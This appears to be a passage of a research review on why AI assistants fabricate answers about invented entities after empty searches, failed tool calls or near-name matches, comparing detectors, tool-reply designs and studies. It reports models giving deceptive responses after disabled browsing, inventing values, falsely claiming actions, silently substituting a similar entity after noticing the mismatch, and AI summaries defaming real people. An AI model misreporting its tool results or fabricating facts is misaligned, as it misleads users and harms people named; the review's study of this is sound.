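The score-based predictor misses most failures. The judge catches most of them, but it also interferes with about three in ten questions that the index could answer. This interference lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on answerable questions by only about one percentage point, presumably partly because the model already got about 70% of them wrong. Haiku 4.5 started with higher accuracy and lost more, falling from 54% to 45% on HotpotQA.

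The paper concludes that the detector is now the main limitation for assistants that respond to null results. This is convincing for Qwen3-8B, which normally searches only once or twice, but looks too optimistic for Haiku 4.5. Haiku received at least one null result from the score-based predictor on 67% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions, yet its abstention rate rose only from 40.7% to 42.0%.

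The likely explanation is that Haiku searches about six times per HotpotQA question. Suppose a detector catches each failed search with probability r, independently of the others, and reports a null result. Over n failed searches, the chance of at least one null result is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, but the chance that every search returns one is only rⁿ. With r = 0.6 and n = 4, these are 97% and 13%. In most runs, the detector would therefore miss at least one failed search, and the assistant would receive irrelevant passages it could use. Real misses are probably correlated, which would narrow the gap, but more searches would still give the detector more chances to miss one. A designer might do better to judge all the searches for a question together.

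False refusals also look worse once we consider how common unanswerable questions are. The study gave them the same weight as answerable ones. In ordinary use they may be rare. If a share u of questions is unanswerable, the detector catches a share r of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of flagged questions that really are unanswerable is

$$\frac{ur}{ur+(1-u)f}$$

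If one question in twenty were unanswerable, the HotpotQA figures imply that 22% of the questions flagged by the score-based predictor would actually be unanswerable, and only 10% of those flagged by the judge. Most null results would concern things that are in the index. An assistant that always accepted them would fabricate less about Dock Hill but would wrongly report many real collieries as untraceable.

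A wholly absent subject may be easier to detect than a missing article. Veselý, Průšek and Franc (2026), in *Your Retriever Already Knows*, built a score-based predictor for a Czech nuclear regulator with a collection of 517 pages. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. It reached 0.934 when the failures were questions on topics the collection did not cover, but 0.764 when the answer was in the collection and the search had failed to fetch it. According to the paper, absent topics produce a flat list of scores in which no passage stands out.

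The top score alone was no better than chance at detecting absent topics (AUROC 0.489), which is further evidence against using a minimum score as a simple remedy. The predictor also did better than a language model that read the retrieved pages (0.864), and it took 2 milliseconds per question, compared with about 6 seconds for the language model.

These figures are probably too favourable for invented names. GPT-4o wrote the absent-topic questions, and the predictor's features include the length and punctuation of the question, so it may have partly learned how GPT-4o phrases such questions. In a larger benchmark of eight subject areas, its AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.706 when it had no training examples from the area it was tested on. More basically, absent topics differ from Dock Hill, which is an invented name on a topic that any large collection covers well. In the made-up collection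 from earlier, the passage on the 1984–85 strike scores clearly higher than the others, so the list of scores is not flat.

Some systems already put a step between the search and the answer. In *Search, Do not Guess* (2026), a language model reads the retrieved documents and passes on only the relevant facts, or outputs "No helpful information found" if there are none. This produces a null result without changing the search engine. But its design is similar to that of the language-model judge, and it may have the same problem with false refusals.

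### Searches that can come back empty

A tool does not need to predict a miss if its search method returns nothing when nothing matches. Exact text search, for example, returns an empty result if no line of a document contains the string. In *Beyond Top-K*, Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) compared exact text search with other methods on one document, a 780-page financial report of the Indian state of Gujarat, using one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five of their 51 questions have no answer in the report. Some of these ask for a quantity that the report does not give, such as an interest rate where it lists only amounts of interest. These questions involve missing evidence or false premises, not nonexistent entities.

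When the system fetched passages using embeddings, which the paper calls dense retrieval, the model answered four of the five questions anyway. It answered three when the system combined embeddings with keywords, and two with BM25 alone. When the model could run plain text searches and read the surrounding lines, it answered none. The model declined eleven answerable questions with dense retrieval but none with this tool, so a general reluctance to answer does not explain the result.

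Five questions are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the other results in the comparison fit the pattern less well. An assistant using a second version of the text-search tool, which also ignores formatting and the commas in numbers, answered two of the five. An assistant that could run repeated searches by embeddings answered none, but it also declined eight answerable questions. A difference of four to none on the same five questions gives a p-value of 0.125 in the paired test that the paper uses for its main results, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Tamang and colleagues call the pattern "suggestive at best".

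An equally small result suggests the opposite. *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* (2026) includes 12 questions that cannot be answered from its collection of physics papers. The system abstained on all 12 when it used a hybrid search, the same kind that led to three answers out of five on the Gujarat report. Its prompt included an instruction to use a fixed abstention phrase whenever the evidence was insufficient, which may have mattered more than the search method.

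Exact text search is useful for checking an invented name. A search for the phrase "Dock Hill" returns nothing unless a page contains it, so no detector is needed. But the method depends on exact spelling, so it would also return nothing for a real colliery if pages used a variant of its name. It also helps only if the assistant searches for the distinctive part of the name, which assistants do not reliably do.

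### From missing evidence to invented names

Memory is the biggest obstacle to applying the index-hole results to invented names. Ignoring a null result was partly justified for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 because they recalled the right answer 39% of the time, but there is no right answer to recall about an invented event such as the Dock Hill strike.

The two models might abstain much more when asked about an invented name. Apart from Search-R1, the assistants in the table above that knew fewer of the answers abstained more often after a null result. Haiku 4.5 shows the same pattern across two datasets. On Natural Questions, it was right from memory 15% of the time with ordinary passages and abstained on 34% of questions after an explained null result. On HotpotQA, the figures were 9% and 80%. Perhaps a null result leads a model to abstain when it has no better answer to give, and a model that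 recognises nothing in the name "Dock Hill" would therefore abstain.

The other possibility is that these models tend to answer whether or not they know. After a null result, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 were wrong slightly more often than they were right. If they had answered only when they knew, they would have made far fewer errors. Some of these errors may not be real, because the study scored answers by matching text and marked some correct ones as wrong, but this is unlikely to explain most of them. Newer models are not clearly more cautious. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, and gives both more right and more wrong answers.

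The two explanations imply different results for invented names, which Chandradevan and colleagues did not include. An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by giving the same assistants a null result for a list of invented names. My guess is that both explanations are partly true, and that the two Claude models would abstain well over 3% of the time but still far less often than the Qwen models.

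*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 889 flawed questions, but its search tool always returned three Wikipedia documents, so no search came back empty. Each question involved a longer chain of reasoning that contained a false premise, an unknowable answer or a missing detail. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, declined for the right reason on 42.9% of all the questions and 59.0% of those with a false premise. GPT-5.4 answered 72.7% of all the questions as if nothing were wrong. Others kept searching, and Qwen3.6-27B used all eight of its searches without giving an answer on 54.8% of the questions.

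A false premise doesn't have to involve a nonexistent entity, and the chains make these questions harder than one about Dock Hill. Still, the results suggest that we can't count on a model to stop by itself when there is nothing to find. When the models did decline, they gave the right reason 85% to 98% of the time, so they seem to have more trouble deciding to stop than explaining what is wrong with the question.

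The effect of telling an assistant to be cautious also changes when the subject is invented. On Natural Questions, the system-prompt instruction raised Opus 5.5's abstention by 21 points, but its wrong answers fell by only 2 points while its correct answers from memory fell by 19. This is a poor tradeoff for real subjects, because the instruction mostly suppressed correct answers. An invented subject has no correct answers to suppress, so every additional abstention prevents a fabrication. But the assistant isn't told whether a subject is real, so a developer who sets one rule for both kinds must decide how many correct answers to give up.

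The wording of the null result may also have a different effect in the Dock Hill case. The explanation given in the experiment was that the index might lack the information, which was true for those questions. For Dock Hill, the same explanation gives the assistant a reason to think that the strike happened but is missing from the index, and so to fall back on memory. A keyword index could return a more specific result, such as that no page contains the phrase "Dock Hill", along with the number of pages searched. This would be accurate whether or not the strike took place, and the assistant could see which part of the question had no match.

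## Invented values after empty or failed tool calls

Assistants also look things up in databases and through APIs, which let one program request data from another. These tools return a value in a named field, such as an account balance or a count of matching records, whereas a document search returns passages. A failed lookup may return an error message, an empty field, zero rows or a reply that breaks off partway. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 often answered correctly from memory after a null result, but an assistant can rarely do so after a failed lookup, because information such as a private account balance is not in any model's training data. In that respect, a failed lookup resembles a question about the Dock Hill strike. But the studies below concern missing evidence, since each treats the requested information as real.

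### When the browsing tool breaks

The simplest case is a tool that doesn't work at all. In the system card for GPT-5, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models invented information when a tool such as web browsing was unreliable, and made up answers about images missing from the conversation. An assistant that can't open a page still has the page's address and whatever the user wrote about it. An address ending in "dock-hill-strike-1912" would be enough for a plausible summary of a page the assistant never read. Assistants may also claim tools they don't have. Anthropic's help page *Claude is producing links that don’t work* warns that Claude can falsely claim to have sent an email.

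OpenAI asked its models questions that required browsing and made every call to the browsing tool return an error. The older model o3 gave a deceptive response 61% of the time, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 did so 11% of the time. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 9.4% for GPT-5.1 and 9.1% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5's training had included tasks with disabled tools, so the test resembled that training.

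However, GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 on a related test, in which OpenAI removed the images from questions about them. GPT-5 failed 9% of the time, and GPT-5.2 failed 54% of the time. GPT-5.2's failure rate rose to 88.8% when the prompt required a strict format, such as a single integer, that left no room to mention the missing image.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simpler test. The model receives a task that would normally require search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a slightly revised version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol. These ratios show a large improvement, but they don't show how often the newer models still fail.

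The test also measures disclosure, which is different from fabrication. A model that answered "I couldn't search, but the Dock Hill strike began in May 1912" would pass even if it made up the date, while one that answered correctly from memory would fail if it didn't mention the broken tool.

Anthropic runs similar tests for what it calls input hallucinations. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes these as cases where Claude claims to have tools it doesn't have or invents the content of missing inputs. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 responded honestly to 89.5% of prompts that asked for an unavailable tool and 91.8% of prompts that referred to missing material.

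### Failures that look like successes

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, compared obvious tool failures with less obvious ones. They wrote 1,024 requests for exact values in fictional company systems, such as a bank account balance or a patient's latest haemoglobin reading. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to call the tool, which returned the same unusable reply on every retry. For two of the eight failure types, the reply carried an error status. For the other six, the status was "ok" but the reply contained no usable value.

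A response counted as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's reply could not support, or if it declined but invented a reason, such as a privacy policy. The table covers the 688 requests within the tool's declared purpose, 86 for each failure type. One system prompt told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, and a neutral prompt omitted this instruction.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest: told to use the tool's value | Dishonest: neutral prompt |
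|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder reading "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% | 30.2% |
| Corrupted text in place of the value | ok | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% | 7.0% |
| A reply without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| A reply that broke off before the value | ok | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% | 1.2% |
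| A timeout | error | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| All types | | 14.1% | 10.2% |

An error status clearly reduces dishonesty. Sethi and colleagues conclude that it governs the outcome almost entirely, but the rates also vary widely among replies with status "ok". Under the first prompt, the model was dishonest in only 3 of 86 cases when the reply broke off before the value, close to the zero for errors. The model did worst when the reply contained something else in place of the answer. Similarly, Chandradevan and colleagues found that in document search, removing irrelevant passages helped far more than warning about them.

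The 45.3% figure is less alarming than it looks, because the study counts two different responses as fabrication. Some answers pass on a useless reply that most users would notice, such as "the balance is [REDACTED]", while others give an invented balance that looks real, such as "$4,182.30".

The empty-result row is the most relevant to Dock Hill. The model responded dishonestly to only 8.1% of these replies, even under the less favourable prompt. This somewhat supports the idea that a model abstains after a null result when it has no better answer. But a model has much less to base a guess on when asked for an account number than when asked about a miners' strike, and Gemini 2.5 Flash may behave differently from the Claude models that ignored null results.

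The scoring also assumes that the record exists. Sethi and colleagues count it as fabrication when a model reads missing data as "none", but "none" would be the right answer if the account didn't exist.

### Instructions for a failed lookup

The effect of instructing Gemini 2.5 Flash to use the tool's value is uncertain. The overall fabrication rate was 14.1% with the instruction and 10.2% without it, but a more strongly worded version gave 12.1%, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. The evidence is clearer for three other models, where the same instruction raised the fabrication rate by 6 percentage points on gpt-oss-120b, 15 on gpt-oss-20b and 17 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The instruction specifies where to get the answer but not what to do if there is none.

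Software frameworks for building agents have the same gap. Sethi and colleagues audited the default system prompts of nine frameworks and found that none included guidance on handling errors or unusable replies. They then tested three of these prompts and measured dishonesty rates of 24.7% with CrewAI's, 13.4% with LlamaIndex's and 12.1% with smolagents'. CrewAI's prompt has the firmest instruction to give a final answer. The comparison is rough because the researchers tested the CrewAI and LlamaIndex prompts under a different protocol from the smolagents prompt.

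The best remedy in the study was a required status line at the top of the response, where the model had to write whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". The instruction listed the conditions that count as failure. This cut dishonesty from 14.1% to 0.9%, while telling the model to check the tool's reply, without a named way to report failure, cut it only to 6.5%. When the researchers added the status line to the framework prompts, the rate fell to 3.6% for LlamaIndex and 5.8% for smolagents. CrewAI's rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on the half of the subject areas that the researchers had held back for the final test.

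These gains are probably somewhat overstated. The conditions in the instruction closely match the failure types in the benchmark, so the instruction might not catch a new kind of failure. Because every tool reply in the benchmark was unusable, a model could also have scored perfectly by always writing "FAILED" and reporting the failure, and the results can't show how often the status line would make a model reject a good value.

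The line also gives an error and an empty result the same label. An assistant that followed it would avoid inventing a date for the Dock Hill strike, but it might tell the user that the lookup had failed when it had worked and there was nothing to find.

### Zero rows as evidence of absence

The opposite mistake is to treat a faulty lookup as proof that something doesn't exist. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this can happen with commercial APIs. One people-search service returned 28,417 matches when the seniority filter was "vp" and none when it was "vice_president". Neither reply contained an error, so the empty result could be misread as showing that no vice presidents worked at companies of the size searched, when the service just uses a different term.

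Li and colleagues gave ordinary search tasks to twelve models and ran the resulting queries against live services. One filter, for a person's department, accepted eighteen terms, but its description gave only one example, "executive". All 88 scored attempts failed because the models chose sensible words, such as "engineering" or "security", that the service didn't accept.

The researchers then let the models continue for up to four turns and write a final answer. Of 192 runs, 94 ended on a reply with zero rows. In 41% of those 94, the model told the user that nothing matched, which is called a false denial here, and in 28% it did so without any hedge. In another 12%, the model invented a figure. In one answer, the model gave the number of engineers at US companies as 5 to 7 million without saying that this was an estimate from memory. A single model produced eight of the invented figures,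 which is most of them, so the 12% may not be typical of models in general.

The models tried another value in only 11 of the 94 runs, and none of those retries recovered the data. Several moved from "information security" to "security" and then "cybersecurity", but the service's term was "it". In one run, the model dropped the filter and received 42.6 million rows unrelated to the department in question.

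Such failures change what an empty result can prove. The earlier formula for repeated searches assumed that each search had some chance α of finding an item that was in the records. Suppose there is also a probability m that the service doesn't recognise the filter, in which case every retry fails for the same reason. The probability that the item is there after k searches with zero rows is then

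$$\frac{p\,M}{1-p+p\,M},\qquad M=m+(1-m)(1-\alpha)^k$$

With p = 0.5 and α = 0.6 as before, and m = 0.5, three empty searches lower the probability from 50% to 35%. Without m, they lowered it to 6%. Further retries cannot bring it below 33%.

A different query can reveal much more than a retry. Suppose a labour archive files strikes under "industrial dispute", and the assistant searches for Dock Hill with the filter "strike" and gets zero rows. If it then searches for the national strike of 1984–85 with the same filter and also gets zero rows, the filter is at fault. Li and colleagues suggest a similar check, in which the assistant repeats the original query without the filter. The assistant must not then treat the new results as an answer to the original question.

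The service can also prevent the error. When Li and colleagues put the accepted terms into the machine-readable definition of the department filter, failures fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. They also sent altered values to 27 vendors in a wider test. All 111 unacceptable values produced an error in fields with machine-readable rules, but 44 of 61 failed silently in fields whose rules existed only as prose. The researchers made these calls through Monid, a company they are affiliated with, and its software issued 110 of the 111 errors. The result therefore shows more about what a checking layer can do with explicit rules than about how the vendors behave.

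Even a visible list of options can mislead the model if it is incomplete. One car-sales service described its condition filter as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for these, the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts. They received plausible results for a broader category than the user had requested, and nothing in the reply indicated the change.

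### Partial data

An incomplete tool result can be more harmful than an empty one. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four models 30 tasks that involved files, databases and a local web server, and made one of the tools fail partway through. Each task had another route to the correct answer. Across 2,100 runs with nine types of fault, the models were right 45.6% of the time and admitted failure or gave no result 37.1% of the time. In the remaining 17.3%, they asserted something wrong or unsupported, which the researchers counted as fabrication. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated least often (5.5%) and Llama 3.1 8B most often (25.9%).

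To separate the effect of the reply from that of the fault, the researchers made the same tool fail at the same point in 27 of the tasks and changed only what it returned:

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| An explicit denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

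The explicit denial more than halved fabrication, but the share of honest failures barely changed. Almost all the gain was in correct answers, presumably because a model that knew the data was unavailable looked for it elsewhere. When a question is about a nonexistent entity, there is nowhere else to find a correct answer. The experiment doesn't show whether those runs would have ended in abstention or fabrication if the data had been unavailable elsewhere too.

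Explicit denials still led to fabrication in 16.0% of runs, while error messages in the other study led to almost none. The choice of models explains part of this difference. DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated after a denial, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 33% of the time. The tasks in the study with explicit denials were also longer, which gave the models more chances to go wrong.

Some of what Kaynar and colleagues call fabrication is closer to a mistake than to invention. In one run, a model reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows" when the true figure was $48,750. It had correctly added the rows it received, but it had received only half of them, so the false part was its claim that the total covered all rows.

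The models seldom treated such data as faulty. In 554 of 609 runs with partial or malformed replies, they repeated the faulty call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. An instruction to report unavailable data and never invent values lowered overall fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%. For truncated results, though, the rate was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it. A model that hasn't detected the missing data has no basis for applying the instruction. Written reasoning before each action seemed to help the models detect missing data, since removing it raised overall fabrication to 25.6%.

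The researchers also built a checking system in which a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could send corrections to the first model after an error appeared. Before an answer was final, ordinary software checked whether any of its main values appeared in the tool outputs and recalculated simple totals. If a check failed, the first model could revise its answer once. An early version relied on the second model to judge whether an answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 against 46).

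The final version raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. On truncated results, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The checking system was not triggered in 224 of those 324 runs because no error had appeared.

The software check would have a similar weakness if applied to web search. It would reject "May 1912" as the date of the Dock Hill strike if no tool output contained that date, but it would accept "March 1984" because that date appears in a retrieved passage, even though the passage is about another strike.

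### What a tool reply needs to contain

A tool reply that prevents a model from inventing values can encourage it to deny things that exist, and the reverse. Sethi and colleagues suggest converting quiet failures into explicit errors before they reach the model. This makes sense for a corrupted or redacted value, but an empty result may be a correct answer. If every empty result became an error, an assistant could never report that an archive has no record of Dock Hill. Returning a plain zero for every failed lookup would cause the opposite problem, because the assistant would deny that real strikes happened.

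The reply therefore has to distinguish these cases. For a lookup of the strike's date in a labour archive, it might do so as follows:

| What happened | What the reply should contain | What the assistant can then tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| The archive was offline | An error status and no value | "I couldn't check the archive." |
| The archive doesn't recognise the filter "strike" | An error that lists the accepted terms | Nothing yet, since it should search again |
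| The search worked and found no match | Zero matches, the filters used and the number of records searched | "The archive has no record of a Dock Hill strike." |
| The archive lists the strike without a date | The record, with a note that the date is unknown | "The archive lists the strike but gives no date." |
| The reply broke off | The number of rows returned out of the total | "I received only part of the records." |

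The first two rows have the most evidence. In the second, the detail in the error message matters. In the vendor tests, all 113 rejections by Monid's software named the faulty field and its accepted values. The 14 rejections by the vendors themselves contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400". Li and colleagues argue that an agent can correct its query after a detailed message but can only guess after a generic one.

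Including a row count when a tool's reply is cut off has less evidence behind it, but it addresses the case that Kaynar and colleagues' checking system mostly missed. A count such as "50 of 120 rows" would give both the model and the software a sign that rows are missing.

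## Answers about a similarly named real entity

A labour archive can return no matches for the fictitious Dock Hill miners' strike, but a web search will usually return pages about real strikes. The assistant may then take a detail from one of those pages and present it as a fact about the Dock Hill strike. Users are unlikely to notice unless the reply names the real strike.

### How a detail moves to the wrong name

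A near match ranks high because it shares words with the question. Suppose a user asks when the Dock Hill miners' strike began, and the top passage says the strike at Hem Heath colliery began in March 1984. The passage fits the question except for the place. The model can then write "The Dock Hill miners' strike began in March 1984", or just "It began in March 1984". In both cases, it has invented only the link between the date and the name.

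The passage may not contain the name that would reveal the mismatch. Search systems often cut documents into short pieces, and a piece from the middle of an article on Hem Heath might refer only to "the pit" and "the strike". If the tool also returns the article's title, the model can compare the two names, but it may not do so.

A citation doesn't help much, because it links to a real page about the similarly named entity. A user who checks only the date in the answer will find it there.

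Resemblance to a real name seems to encourage fabrication even without search. Jung and Gonen found that the more closely an invented name resembled the real one it came from, the more often models supplied details about it. The correlation was weak (0.21) but positive for all seven open models in the comparison.

### Substitution, blending and open alternatives

When a model silently substitutes a similarly named real entity, its answer is at least true of that entity. March 1984 is the right date for the national strike, and a user who reads the linked page may notice the substitution.

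In a blend, the model combines facts about several entities under one name. It could write, based on the search results for Dock Hill, that the strike began in July 1984, when miners at Hem Heath walked out alongside dock workers. The national dock strike did begin that July, and Hem Heath did go through the miners' strike, but the event described never happened. Each part has a source, so a user who checks them separately may find nothing wrong.

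The assistant can use the same page without misleading anyone by openly offering an alternative: "I found no Dock Hill strike. Did you mean the one at Hem Heath?" This is the best reply when the user has probably misspelled or half remembered a real name. A question about the "Hem Heth" strike is an easy case, and the assistant can give the date along with the corrected name so the user doesn't have to ask again. The suggestion is weaker for Dock Hill, because many other pits joined the same strike and nothing in the question points to Hem Heath. In that case, it may be better to say only that the search found no Dock Hill strike.

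Suggestions are riskier when the subject is a person. If a user asks about someone's criminal record and the search finds only a namesake's, asking "Did you mean...?" links the two people in the user's mind. The assistant would do better to say that it found no record for the person the user asked about.

*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) studies real entities that share a name. Lee, Ye and Choi argue that when one entity is much better known than the others, an answer about it can be more useful than an abstention, even if the answer doesn't specify which entity it describes. For example, most people who ask where Michael Jordan went to school mean the basketball player. But an answer can specify this by adding just three words, "the basketball player", and the argument doesn't apply to invented names, which have no best-known bearer.

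### Why a count of fabrications can't judge substitution

Jung and Gonen's metric counts every answer that isn't an abstention as a hallucination, on the grounds that any detail about an invented thing must be made up. This reasoning fails when a model answers about a real thing instead without saying so. In one of their examples, the model is asked about a "deathinducing excitation" and explains the death-inducing signaling complex, which is real. The explanation may be entirely correct, but a grader would first have to work out which real thing the model was describing, and the reply may not make that clear.

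For this reason, Jung and Gonen exclude such answers in principle, but their published rates still include some. Among the answers scored as hallucinations, they found 3,656 that never repeated the invented name. To find small changes of name, they kept the answers whose name differed from the invented one by at most 0.2 on a 0-to-1 measure of character differences. In 327 of these, the name in the answer occurred in the Dolma collection, so it probably belonged to something real.

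The researchers read 97 of the 327 answers. In 54, the model changed only the spelling, for example by writing "constant flow element" for "constantflow element". In 29, it switched to a different concept, and 14 were unclear. Even if all 327 answers counted as abstentions, the average hallucination rate would fall by only 0.45 percentage points.

That small figure is weak evidence about substitution in general, because it covers only tiny changes of name. Turning "Dock Hill miners' strike" into "Hem Heath miners' strike" takes 8 single-character edits in a name of 24 characters, a difference of 0.33, so the check would have missed it. Above the 0.2 limit, Jung and Gonen's method mostly picked up extraction errors and answers that openly mentioned the change. The models also answered without search, so they had not retrieved a page about a near match.

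### Documents about namesakes

*AmbigDocs* tested whether models can distinguish real entities that share a name when given text about each one. Lee and colleagues found such entities through Wikipedia's disambiguation pages and had language models write 36,098 questions about them. Each question uses only the shared name, as in "When did Senator Grundy serve in the United States Senate?", and comes with a passage for each valid answer. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930, so a complete reply gives both periods, each with the senator's full name.

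The table shows how often five models gave each type of answer when they received only relevant passages. The second GPT-4 column gives the results when the prompt also included two worked examples of complete answers.

| Type of answer | Example | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with worked examples | Four other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | "Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930." | 38.9% | 58.6% | 7.0–32.8% |
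| Partial | "Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838." | 25.0% | 24.0% | 32.1–47.4% |
| Ambiguous | "Senator Grundy served from 1829 to 1838." | 12.0% | 3.4% | 4.4–22.7% |
| Merged | "Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930, and again from 1829 to 1838." | 21.0% | 12.8% | 18.9–23.0% |
| No answer | "The passages do not give the dates." | 3.1% | 1.2% | 2.0–7.7% |

The merged example is shortened from a real Llama 2 7B reply, in which a senator leaves office in 1930 and returns in 1829. The true rate of such blends is probably somewhat lower than the table shows, because the automatic classifier labeled any reply "merged" if it fitted no other type, including replies that gave the full name of one senator but not the other.

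The models could read individual passages well enough but had difficulty handling several namesakes at once. When GPT-4 received one relevant passage at a time, its replies contained 86% of the words in the correct answers, compared with 63% when it received the passages together.

Ordinary search results often don't show that difficulty. When Lee and colleagues retrieved five passages by embeddings instead of supplying the right ones, the five included only 1.2 relevant passages on average, although each question had almost three valid answers. If the results mention only Felix Grundy, nothing in them indicates that there was a second senator. A user who asks about an invented Senator Grundy from another state could get Felix Grundy's dates in the same way.

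The models in *AmbigDocs* are now several generations old, and newer ones are much better at telling two people apart when they have text about both. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), versions of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT answered 2,925 questions, without tools, about which of two scientists fits a description. Given only the two names, they chose wrongly on 2.5% to 37.2% of the questions, depending on the model and how much it reasoned first. With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, they chose wrongly on 0% to 3.4%, and six of the eight set-ups made no errors.

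However, this does not test similar names, and one of the two scientists is always the right choice. If a user asked about an invented scientist, both profiles would be wrong.

### Facts bound to the wrong entity in long searches

Newer models still mix up facts when they have to carry them across dozens of pages. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 1,243 failed runs by eight open models on hard browsing questions and labelled the earliest decisive error in each. In 141 runs (11.3%), that error was "entity-relation misbinding", meaning the model had found relevant facts but attached them to the wrong person, organisation, role, date or work. This category includes confusing people with the same name, but also errors such as reversing a relation, so name confusion alone must account for less than 11.3% of the runs.

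That figure is also a share of failures. Misbinding occurred in about 4% of all 3,500 runs, or somewhat more if it also occurred among the 431 wrong runs that the researchers discarded before labelling.

About half of the misbinding errors came in the final third of a run, compared with 30% of the errors where the model never looked for the right evidence. This may be because a longer search turns up more people and dates to confuse. Models rarely recovered on their own, and they made another 16.7 tool calls on average after the decisive error, whatever its type.

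In one of the two runs that Liang and colleagues print in detail, the question is to find the smallest cube number that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. No such number exists, because by Fermat's Last Theorem a cube is never the sum of two positive cubes. A famous near match is 1729, the smallest number that is a sum of two positive cubes in two ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³), but it isn't a cube itself.

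OpenResearcher, the model in this run, worked out that 1729 is not a cube and considered replying that no such number exists. It then reasoned that the expected answer was probably 1729, because many sources wrongly call it a "cube number", and searched for support. Its final reply presents 1729 as "the smallest integer" with the property, without mentioning that the question asked for a cube.

This is silent substitution, made after the model had detected the mismatch. A number described in words isn't quite the same kind of nonexistent entity as Dock Hill, which has a name, but both can lead a model to answer about something similar that exists. Liang and colleagues classified the error as neglect of a constraint, so the 11.3% figure doesn't include every answer about the wrong thing.

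### Merged identities in the news

News reports show that blending can harm real people and companies. They provide little evidence of how often assistants do this with invented names, partly because an invented event, such as a strike that never happened, involves no one who would complain.

In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after its leaders read a false claim online that he had convictions for sexual offences. According to a *Globe and Mail* report copied in the AI Incident Database, Google's AI-generated search summary had blended MacIsaac's biography with that of another man who appears to have the same last name. MacIsaac told reporters that the false content came from articles about that man and that Google had apologised (Lethbridge Herald, 2025). The First Nation also apologised.

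MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026. Powless (2026) reported in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* that he ended the suit on 29 July. The Canadian Press (2026) also reported the withdrawal in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit*.

Google's summaries linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription schemes, as So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. The Regional Court of Munich found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies and that the search results didn't contain the claims. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and issued a temporary injunction, which Google said it would appeal. The article doesn't mention whether the companies had similar names, so this may have been a different kind of confusion.

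GDELT Project's *Generative Search*, an undated blog post, describes a harmless example that is easier to trace. The post reports a search for the active ingredient in Comet, a cleaning powder. The AI summary named an ingredient but added that Comet was also known as "HTTP Streaming" and "HTTP server push", which are names for a web technology called Comet. The first several pages of ordinary search results were only about the cleaner. The error recurred several times that day but was gone three days later. A user who saw only the later summary would not have known about the error, and a developer who tests a name only once can be misled in the same way.

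### Comparing the names

The Munich court pointed out that Google could at least compare its statements with the websites behind them. When a question names something, the comparison should include the name, with the assistant or a separate program checking whether a passage is about that thing before the assistant uses it.

Counting shared words is too crude for this, since a passage on the 1984–85 miners' strike contains half the words in "Dock Hill miners' strike". Weighting the words by rarity works better. With the weights from the made-up collection of 1,000 passages, the share of the name that this passage covers is

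$$\frac{3.89+3.21}{7.60+7.60+3.89+3.21}=0.32$$

A passage that described the Dock Hill strike would score 1. But if ten passages in the collection mentioned docks, the weight of "dock" would fall to 4.56. A passage on the national dock strike that also mentioned miners would then cover 61% of the name. A stricter rule would require the exact phrase "Dock Hill".

Strict name-matching rules wrongly reject pages when a real thing has several spellings. In Jung and Gonen's sample of 50 close matches, the changed name referred to the same concept in 25 cases and a different one in 20; the other 5 were unclear. Rejecting every small difference would therefore often discard the right page, while accepting them all would often let a substitution through. The researchers used the comparison to check their benchmark, so it shows that names are hard to match but doesn't measure how well a name check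 would protect users.

### Asking for a second detail

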